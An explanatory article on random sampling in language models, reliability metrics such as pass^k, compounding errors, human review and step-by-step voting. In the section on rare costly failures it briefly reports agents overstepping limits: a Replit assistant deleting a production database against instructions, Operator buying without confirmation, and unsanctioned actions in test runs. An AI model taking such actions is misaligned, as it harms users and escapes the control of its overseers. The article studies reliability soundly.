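# Random outputs of language models and the case for and against running them at scale without human review

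## How a language model chooses its words, and how reliability is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Because of this random choice, the same model can answer the same request correctly one time and incorrectly another.

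A person who reads every answer can tolerate random outputs. But many companies want models to handle thousands of requests a day involving customer accounts or program code, with the output taking effect before anyone has looked at it. People disagree about whether random outputs rule this out, and most of the disagreement depends on a few definitions and some elementary probability.

### From scores to words

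The pieces of text are *tokens*: whole words, or fragments of longer ones, from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. A model produces them one at a time, from left to right, and each new token joins the text from which the model computes the next. The technical word for this is *autoregressive*. In symbols, the probability of a whole passage is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

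At each position the network first computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these scores *logits*. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. Suppose a customer-service model has written "Your order is eligible for a" and the only possible next tokens are "refund" with a score of 2, "replacement" with 1 and "discount" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At 0.5, they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens, so "refund" goes from about 7 times as likely as "discount" to about 55 times as likely. Raising the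 temperature to 2 flattens the distribution to roughly 51%, 31% and 19%. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

### Why designers sample at all

Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word, often made earlier language models repeat themselves. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year, continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of continuations were repetitive, compared with 0.28% of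 human-written text. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable whole passage, produced repetitive text in 28.94% of cases.

Holtzman and colleagues also found that each time a phrase repeats, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again, so a procedure that always picks the most likely token cannot leave the loop once it is in. Human writing, by contrast, often uses less probable words. They conjectured that this is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious and so rarely write the most predictable sentence.

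Drawing from the full distribution stopped the loops but made the text incoherent. One continuation about stranded whales contained the invented word "umidauda". The incoherence came from the tail of the distribution, which holds tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Each has a tiny probability, but together they come up often, and once a bad one is drawn, every later token has to continue text that contains it. Designers therefore cut off the tail before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities, commonly in one of three ways.

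Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, the k most probable. With k = 2 in the example above, "discount" drops out, and "refund" and "replacement" rescale to 73.1% and 26.9%. The weakness of this method is that some positions in a sentence have hundreds of reasonable continuations and others have one. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.85, it keeps two tokens at temperature 1 but only "refund" at temperature 0.5, where "refund" alone has a probability of 86.7%. Min-p, the subject of *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is 0.2, the cutoff is 13.3% at temperature 1 and 17.3% at temperature 0.5, so min-p keeps the same tokens as top-p here.

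For some years it was unclear why such crude cutoffs work so well. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model only approximates. This guarantees against gibberish but not against false statements, since "Your order is eligible for a refund" is good English whether or not the order is eligible.

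GPT-2 is long obsolete, and its 73.66% can't be assumed to apply to current models, but sampling is still in use. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on programming tasks. The models' developers recommended temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2.

### Agents, steps and runs

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a database query, reads the result, and repeats this until it ends the task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents at a refund desk. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order. The shop's rules allow one return or one exchange per delivered order, not both. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to find the order, apply the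 rule, work out that the return saves 54.04 dollars and the exchange 41.64, get her consent, and call the return function with the right order number, item and payment method.

Each of those actions is a *step*. A *run* is one complete attempt, from the customer's opening message to the final state of the database. Resetting the database and starting again with the same request begins a second run of the same task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and distinguishes its transcript from its outcome. If an agent says it has booked a flight, that statement is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists. A success rate measures the model together with the software around it, because that software determines which tools the model has and what it reads.

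*Unattended use* means that a model's output takes effect before anyone has looked at it. A refund agent runs unattended if it sends money straight back to the customer's card, but not if an employee has to approve each refund first, even though the model and its error rate are the same in both cases.

Two runs of the same task begin with identical text, so the model draws the first token from the same probabilities in both. Once the runs draw different tokens, the model computes each run's later probabilities from a different text. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, and looked for the first token at which pairs of runs differed. For one of their agents, the median was token 5, about half a percent of the way through.

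They traced one pair of runs in detail, on a request to change a component of the web framework Django. Both runs had the temperature set to zero, which in practice does not remove all variation. Their texts matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one planned to *search* for the component and the other to *check* the source code. The first run went on to search inside a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. This is a chosen example, and the median of 5 measures the first difference in wording, which may not affect the result. Two refund runs that open with "Sure" and "Certainly" differ at the first token but will very likely pay out the same sum. Measuring how often such splits change the result requires counting successes over many runs.

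### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

The simplest measure is *pass@1*, the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. For k runs of the same task, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one succeeds, and *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. Researchers already used pass@k for code generation, which it suits because tests can pick out a program that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* for work like customer service, where an agent can't hold several conversations with the same customer and keep the best one.

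For a single task with success rate p the formulas are short:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three runs, it has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. How good the agent looks therefore depends on whether the job needs every run to succeed or only one.

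In practice nobody knows p. A tester makes n runs of a task, counts c successes, and has to estimate from those. The unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task, meaning one that is right on average over repeated tests, is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts all the ways to pick k of the n runs, and the numerator counts the ways to pick k runs that all succeeded. With 10 runs, 8 successes and k = 3, there are 120 possible trios, of which 56 contain only successes, so the estimate is 46.7%. The corresponding estimate for pass@k is one minus the share of selections that contain only failures, $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Cubing the observed success rate instead gives 0.8³, or 51.2%, which is too high. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that cubing the rate amounts to drawing trios with replacement,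 so a single successful run can be counted two or three times as if it were new evidence.

### Why the average is not enough

A more serious mistake is to average success rates across tasks before raising the result to the power k. Suppose an agent succeeds every time on half its tasks and 80% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 90%, so the chance of eight successes in a row on a task seems to be 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The correct method is to raise each task's success rate to the eighth power and then average the results. This gives 100% for the first half and about 17% for the second, for an average of about 58%. Averaging first gives too low a figure whenever success rates differ between tasks, and the gap widens as the rates become more unequal. If every task either always succeeds or always fails, pass^k equals pass@1 for any k.

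Measured results are much closer to that extreme than the shortcut suggests. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench*. Its pass^8 was a little under 25%, whereas the shortcut gives 0.61 to the eighth power, or about 2%. Part of the variation came from the simulated customer, a second language model. Yao and colleagues ran the customer at temperature 1 and the agent at temperature zero, so the customer's wording differed each time.

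Current models show the same pattern over longer series. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes, insurance claims and requests for software access. A run counted as a success only if the final records were right and nothing else had changed. The last column of the table shows pass^k divided by pass@1, a ratio taken from *SEATauBench* (2026).

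| Model | pass@1 | pass@1 to the 20th power | pass^20 as measured | pass^20 ÷ pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 0.03% | 47.53% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 0.0015% | 17.60% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 0.0002% | 10.93% | 21% |

That ratio is the probability that, after one successful run of a randomly chosen task, the next 19 runs of the same task also succeed. It is about 71% for Claude Opus 5 and about 21% for Qwen3.8-27B. A successful demonstration is therefore fairly good evidence that Claude Opus 5 will do the task reliably but weak evidence that Qwen3.8-27B will, although their pass@1 scores are only 15 points apart. Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs ended cleanly, after valid changes to the records, with nothing in the form of the conversation to show that the job had gone wrong.

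The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the chance that k runs of one task give mixed results, so it also bears on the earlier question about splits. For Qwen3.8-27B, pass@20 was 89.35%, and on about 78% of tasks some of the 20 runs succeeded and some failed. The best agent Bjarnason and colleagues tested was much more consistent, though over only five runs. Its pass@5 was 76.2% and its pass^5 was 49.1%, so all five runs ended the same way about 73% of the time, even though they diverged almost immediately. Most early differences in wording therefore don't change the outcome, but a substantial minority do.

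Pass^k is easy to overinterpret when the concern is scale, because it measures repeated attempts at one task, whereas ten thousand customers bring ten thousand more or less different requests. The expected number of wrong refunds depends only on pass@1. At 90%, it is a thousand in ten thousand, however the failures are spread. Pass^k adds information about how the failures are distributed across requests. For the agent with the two halves, all thousand come from one half of the request types, so a company that could recognise those types in advance would know where to look for errors. An agent with a flat 90% on every type would make just as many errors, but the request type would not help the company find them.

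All of these figures are estimates, and they are less precise than their decimals suggest. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their set-ups ten times without changing anything, and the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a set-up's best and worst runs. They calculate that, at the typical level of noise, detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about nine full runs of the benchmark per agent. More runs do not make up for too few tasks. Rerunning the same 20 refund requests gives a more precise success rate for those requests, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about a new one. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got a standard error of 7.3 points on the average success rate. Treating the 400 runs as independent tasks would have given 2.5 points.

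The tasks can also be faulty. Yao and colleagues read through 40 failed runs and found that typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions had caused 4 of the failures. Later versions of the benchmark include further corrections.

Three positions on unattended use start from these facts. The first is that people must keep checking the output, because a small failure rate compounds over many steps and runs. The second is that the variation can be useful, because if separate attempts go wrong in different ways, repetition and voting can produce a reliable result from unreliable steps. The third is that nobody needs to read the work where an automatic check can tell good results from bad.

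## The case for human review: small error rates multiply

The argument for having a person read a model's work before it takes effect applies even if the model is right 99% of the time. A long task gives the model many chances to make an error that spoils the result, and a large company runs the task thousands of times a day. An error rate that looks negligible in a demonstration can therefore produce wrong results every day.

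### Long chains of steps

Take a task with N steps that must all be right. If each step is right with probability p, given that every step before it was right, the whole task succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success})=p^N$$

The water-bottle refund described earlier has roughly five such steps, from finding the order to calling the return function. With a 99% success rate on each step, the agent gets through all five about 95% of the time, and it does much worse on longer tasks.

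| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.003% | practically 0 | 7 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6,932 |

For a 100-step job to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed 99.99% of the time.

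The formula assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake. Agents do repair some of their mistakes, for instance when a program they have written crashes and they read the error message. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{success})=\bigl(1-(1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^N$$

If an agent gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of success falls below one half at 693 steps instead of 69. The agent can handle a chain ten times as long, but its success rate still falls towards zero as the chain grows. A supporter of human review can therefore accept that agents fix most of their own mistakes and still make this argument. The argument would be weaker if a few hard steps caused almost all the failures, because the length of a task would then be a poor guide to its chance of success.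 Only measurements on real tasks can show whether failures are concentrated in this way.

### LeCun's argument about tokens

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, applies the same formula to single tokens. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. In the slides that PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct, "assuming independence of errors", is

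$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer is correct about 37% of the time. LeCun accepts that training can reduce this error rate, but he holds that nobody can eliminate the problem while models write one token after another, so he proposes a different kind of model. Companies that must use current models could take the same argument as a reason to keep a human reviewer.

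The immediate objection is that the final answer can still be right after a wrong token. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* pointed to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model can write down a wrong result and correct it before giving its final answer, so its chance of a correct answer can go up as the text gets longer.

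Much of the dispute comes from two readings of e. If e is the chance that a token rules out a correct answer no matter what follows, the formula holds as long as e stays the same from token to token. But e must then be tiny, because almost any text can continue with "that was wrong" and a correction. If e is instead the chance of an ordinary mistake, it may well be one in a thousand, but the formula no longer follows, because later text can correct the mistake. LeCun's conclusion requires errors that are both this common and impossible to correct.

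Another commenter defended a different version of the argument. Let P be the distribution of human text and Q the model's distribution, let H be the entropy (the average unpredictability per token), and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are identical. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability under P of about $e^{-nH(P)}$, where this e is the mathematical constant. A typical text by the model has a probability under P of about

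$$e^{-n\,(H(Q)+D(Q\,\|\,P))}$$

If a model's text is at least as unpredictable as human text, any divergence between the two makes the probability that a person would write the model's text, relative to that of typical human text of the same length, shrink exponentially with length. The longer the model writes, the less its output resembles anything people write, and a model that learned by imitation has seen few examples of how to get back on course.

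The reply was that improbable text can still be sensible. Each sentence an agent writes has to make sense given what came before, but the conversation doesn't have to match word for word one that a human clerk might have had. The commenter who had made the argument largely accepted this and became less convinced that language models were doomed, but still expected the danger to vary with the skill. Grammar should hold up over any length, because the internet has many examples of small mistakes followed by correct text. Scientific papers should be harder, because authors seldom publish the mistakes they made while writing them.

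The same commenter had GPT-4 play chess against the engine Stockfish and told it to analyse the board before each move and check afterwards that the move was legal. GPT-4 played well for 24 moves. Then it proposed three ways of recapturing a rook, all of them illegal, chose one and wrote a paragraph arguing that it was legal. One game by a model from 2023 is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows how self-correction can fail. GPT-4 had the positions of the pieces wrong, and it checked its move against those same wrong positions.

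According to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but treats it as an empirical question whether errors are independent and impossible to repair in trained systems that work with a checker. That seems the right way to divide the problem, and the token argument doesn't prove that long answers must fail.

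Human review works better for actions that take effect outside the text. A model can correct a wrong sum in its reasoning without consequence, but once it has sent money to the wrong card or deleted a customer's records, writing a correction does not undo the action. A human reviewer is therefore most useful at the point where an action becomes irreversible.

### Ten thousand tasks a day

Suppose that an agent completes each refund correctly 99.9% of the time, with all its steps included. At 10,000 refunds a day it makes about 10 errors a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is

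$$1-0.999^{10{,}000}\approx 99.995\%$$

The errors may not arrive evenly, however. Every run uses the same model, so if the model misreads a new rule about returns, it may do so for every customer the rule affects. An agent that made no errors for 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth would have the same average of 10 a day. A person reading the output that day could stop the agent after the first few wrong refunds.

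Engineers often count reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that each further nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy was speaking from experience, not citing a measured law. If his remark holds for the refund agent, going from one nine to two removes 900 errors a day, while the same effort to go from three to four removes nine. A company will be tempted to stop when the remaining errors no longer seem worth the work, but somebody will still have to catch them or pay for them.

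Each nine also takes about ten times as much testing to demonstrate. If an agent's true failure rate is q, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives

$$q\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n runs without a failure, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce n clean runs less than 5% of the time. After a hundred clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 300 wrong refunds a day. It takes about 30,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, and an agent with exactly that rate would still make about one error a day.

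A company with 10,000 refunds a day could collect 30,000 runs in three days if someone or something checked every one. But the record will probably include at least one failure unless the agent is much better than the target. An agent that fails once in 100,000 runs has about a 74% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs. A new model or a change to the agent's instructions makes the old record doubtful, and the count may have to start again.

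More runs don't make up for too few tasks, so the rule of three should be applied to the number of tasks when estimating errors with new customers. If one of Li and colleagues' models had succeeded in all 20 runs of all 507 tasks, dividing 3 by the 10,140 runs would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the error rate. Dividing by the 507 tasks would give about 0.6%, or up to 60 errors a day at the refund desk.

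Testers can learn about rare failures without waiting for them to happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates, for each query in a test set, the probability that the model will respond with a particular unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one exact piece of text, a tester can calculate this probability by multiplying the model's probabilities for its tokens, even if the model never produces the text during testing. If the behaviour can take many forms, the tester can estimate the probability by sampling many responses to the same query. A query with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer will almost certainly look safe when a tester tries it once, but the estimated probability shows the risk.

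Most queries have almost no chance of producing a harmful output, and at large volumes the danger comes from the few most likely to produce one. Jones and colleagues found that the riskiest query in a set becomes predictably more likely to produce such an output as the set grows. They fit this pattern to the riskiest queries in a small sample and use it to forecast the risk from a larger number. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power.

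This partly answers the complaint that showing safety at scale takes impossibly many tests. But the tester has to name the behaviour in advance, and the test queries have to resemble the ones real users will send. A refund agent can go wrong in ways nobody thought to look for. Human reviewers have an advantage here because they can notice such errors, although how often they do is a separate question.

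### Rare failures that cost the most

Some errors cost far more than others, which this section has so far ignored. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the refund agent's errors cost 40 dollars each, and the other costs 100,000 dollars because the agent corrupts the order database. At 10 errors a day, the 40-dollar errors cost about 400 dollars a day in total. The expensive error happens about once in 100 days, so it costs an average of 1,000 dollars a day, more than all the others together. A company could run the agent for a month without seeing it. The expensive error occurs once in a million runs, and ruling out a rate that high would take about three million runs without one.

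*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists harmful failures from real use. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, bought something without the user's confirmation. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that 10 of 122 test runs contained unsanctioned actions, although safeguards were off in those runs.

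Older industries set separate limits for their worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing through testing alone that a system meets this target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. The regulator also requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, which would be hard for a language model agent.

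### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, took four questions from such industries and turned them into twelve measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Consistency**: Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? Four metrics compare its outcomes, the kinds of action it takes, the order of those actions, and its use of time and money.
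- **Robustness**: Does it cope with small changes? Three metrics divide its accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy. The alterations are failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability**: Can it tell when it is likely to be wrong? After each task, the agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100. *Calibration* is high if tasks with 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is the chance that a successful task got a higher rating than a failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The *Brier score* combines the two.
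- **Safety**: How often does it break a rule, and how much harm does it do when it does?

For outcome consistency, the researchers take the share of successful runs on each task, $\hat p$, and compute

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

They then average over tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. They corrected an earlier version of the formula after readers pointed out that it mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results.

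The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. It excludes safety because an average could hide the catastrophic damage an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The other was the airline part of *τ-bench*, which they cut to 26 tasks because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In the altered conditions, the researchers made about a fifth of tool calls fail, changed the layout of data, and had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions the way people type, with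 typos and abbreviations. GPT-4o also judged whether the agents had broken safety rules.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, reports accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The tracker concludes that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than the models they replaced.

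Three of Princeton's single-model pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show where the progress on airline tasks came from.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
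| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Free of rule violations | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Average severity of violations (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Predictability accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise in overall reliability from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5. Robustness had almost no room to improve. Consistency rose by a tenth of a point while accuracy nearly quadrupled.

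These figures support the researchers' conclusion less firmly than they seem to, because the scores are not as separate from accuracy as the researchers intend. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can raise its predictability just by solving more tasks. Outcome consistency, by contrast, can be high when accuracy is low, because an agent that fails every time is consistent. In the results on Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*, the least accurate agent, at 12.9%, scores 0.84 for outcome consistency, the same as the most accurate, at 79.2%. Another agent, with an accuracy of 25.7%, has an overall reliability of 0.82. Few companies would prefer it to GPT-5.5, which has an accuracy of 62.8% on the same benchmark but a reliability of 0.79, according to Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5*. A score that starts high for weak models can't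 rise as steeply as accuracy, so some of the gap between the two trends comes from how the researchers built the scale.

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring consistency separately for the reason already given for pass^k, that failures on recognisable tasks are easier to manage. That is a good reason to measure consistency, but it doesn't show how fast reliability is improving.

The separate measurements are more useful than the total. Agents tend to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Most agents recover well when a tool fails, but several lose accuracy when a user rewords the request, especially on GAIA. There, a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search and a different answer.

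Safety violations on these tasks became much rarer but not much less severe. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in about 64% of cases and GPT-5.5 in about 6%, while the average severity of a violation fell only from 0.70 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong amount of money, such as an incorrect charge or refund. The exact severities are rough because there were only 26 tasks and the judge was another language model.

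The small number of tasks limits the other results too. Even a perfect score on 26 tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of about 11%. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one set of surrounding software per benchmark. While auditing the software for GAIA, they found that agents could sometimes get the correct answers from an accessible file or from websites that hosted them. They blocked those routes before publishing the final results. The newest model in the study dates from May 2026, so the study does not include Claude Opus 5, the most consistent of the three models in Li and colleagues' tests shown earlier.

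A company might try to save effort by having people review only the runs the agent is unsure about. This works only if the agent is less confident in its failures than in its successes, an ability called discrimination. An agent whose average confidence matches its success rate may still lack this ability. On the airline tasks, discrimination has generally improved in recent models, and GPT-5.5 scores 0.72. But when Rabanser and colleagues kept only the most confident answers, most agents were no more accurate than on a random selection. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most agents showed some ability to pick out their better answers, but discrimination has not improved noticeably and has worsened in some of the newest models.

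That is the best reason in these results for having people read everything, at least where a mistake has serious consequences. Rabanser and colleagues similarly distinguish tools that assist a person from agents that act alone. Programmers widely adopted coding assistants despite their errors because they could reject a bad suggestion before it did harm. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant. If it ran unattended at the refund desk, it would send out wrong refunds with nothing to mark them as wrong.

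## The case for repetition and voting: reliable results from unreliable steps

A company can catch many wrong refunds by having the model work out the same request several times before paying. Any disagreement between attempts means at least one is wrong. If most attempts agree, their shared answer is more likely to be right than the answer from a single attempt, as long as the attempts tend to make different mistakes.

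Supporters of this approach see a model's unreliability as an ordinary engineering problem, one that can be solved without waiting for a model that makes no mistakes. Memory chips and radio links often corrupt individual bits, but users rarely notice because the hardware uses redundant bits to repair them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues argue in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that language models need similar error correction because their words are sampled at random.

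### Voting on whole answers

The simplest method is to ask the model several times and take the most common answer. Wang and colleagues introduced it for reasoning problems in 2022 under the name *self-consistency*. Suppose the refund agent has to work out whether a return or an exchange saves the customer more money, and each attempt is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three attempts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

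$$0.8^3+3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2=0.896$$

If each attempt is independently right 80% of the time, the majority of five attempts is right 94.2% of the time and the majority of nine 98.0%. But voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, so it lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and the majority of nine only 26.7%.

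With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer will win almost every large vote. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the general rule that as the number of votes from one model grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. This limit can be lower than the accuracy of a single attempt. A model that is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 40% of the time on the other half has a single-attempt accuracy of 65%. If its wrong attempts at each question in the second half all give the same answer, a very large vote will get the first half right and the second half wrong, for an accuracy of 50%.

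Voting on whole answers also works badly for long tasks. At 95% accuracy per step, a run of 20 steps is right about 36% of the time, and a majority of three such runs is right only 29% of the time. Running each step three times and taking the majority answer uses the same number of model calls, but each step is then right 99.3% of the time and the whole task 86%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes why repeating whole runs is wasteful. One run may solve the first part of a problem and another the second, while no run solves both.

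### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues applied step-by-step voting to a very long task, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. When Shojaee and colleagues gave the puzzle to leading reasoning models in 2025, the models did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

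Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move. Every call receives the same strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns one move and the new position. Under the strategy, if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the next move shifts that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the next move is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. Calls don't receive the reasoning of earlier calls, so a faulty call can do harm only by passing on a wrong position.

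For each move, the software collects answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. The chance that the right answer wins follows from a short argument. Suppose that each vote goes to the right answer with probability p and to a single wrong answer with probability 1 − p. In any sequence of votes that the right answer wins, there are some number w of wrong votes and w + k right ones, so the sequence has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first probability is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times the second, whatever w is. Since the sequences pair off in this way, the same ratio gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. As a probability, this is

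$$P(\text{step right})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

and for a task of s steps

$$P(\text{task right})=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

Meyerson and colleagues take the same formulas from the gambler's ruin problem, which asks which of two players goes broke first. They assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer, because several different wrong answers would split those votes.

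At 99% accuracy, a single vote has 99 to 1 odds of being correct. A lead of three votes raises the odds to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. At those odds, a task of 1,048,575 moves still has about one expected error and succeeds about 34% of the time. A lead of four votes raises the odds to about 96 million to 1 and the task's chance of success to about 99%.

| Required lead (k) | 90% accuracy per vote | 99% accuracy per vote | 99.9% accuracy per vote |
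|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | practically 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | practically 0 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 97.6% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

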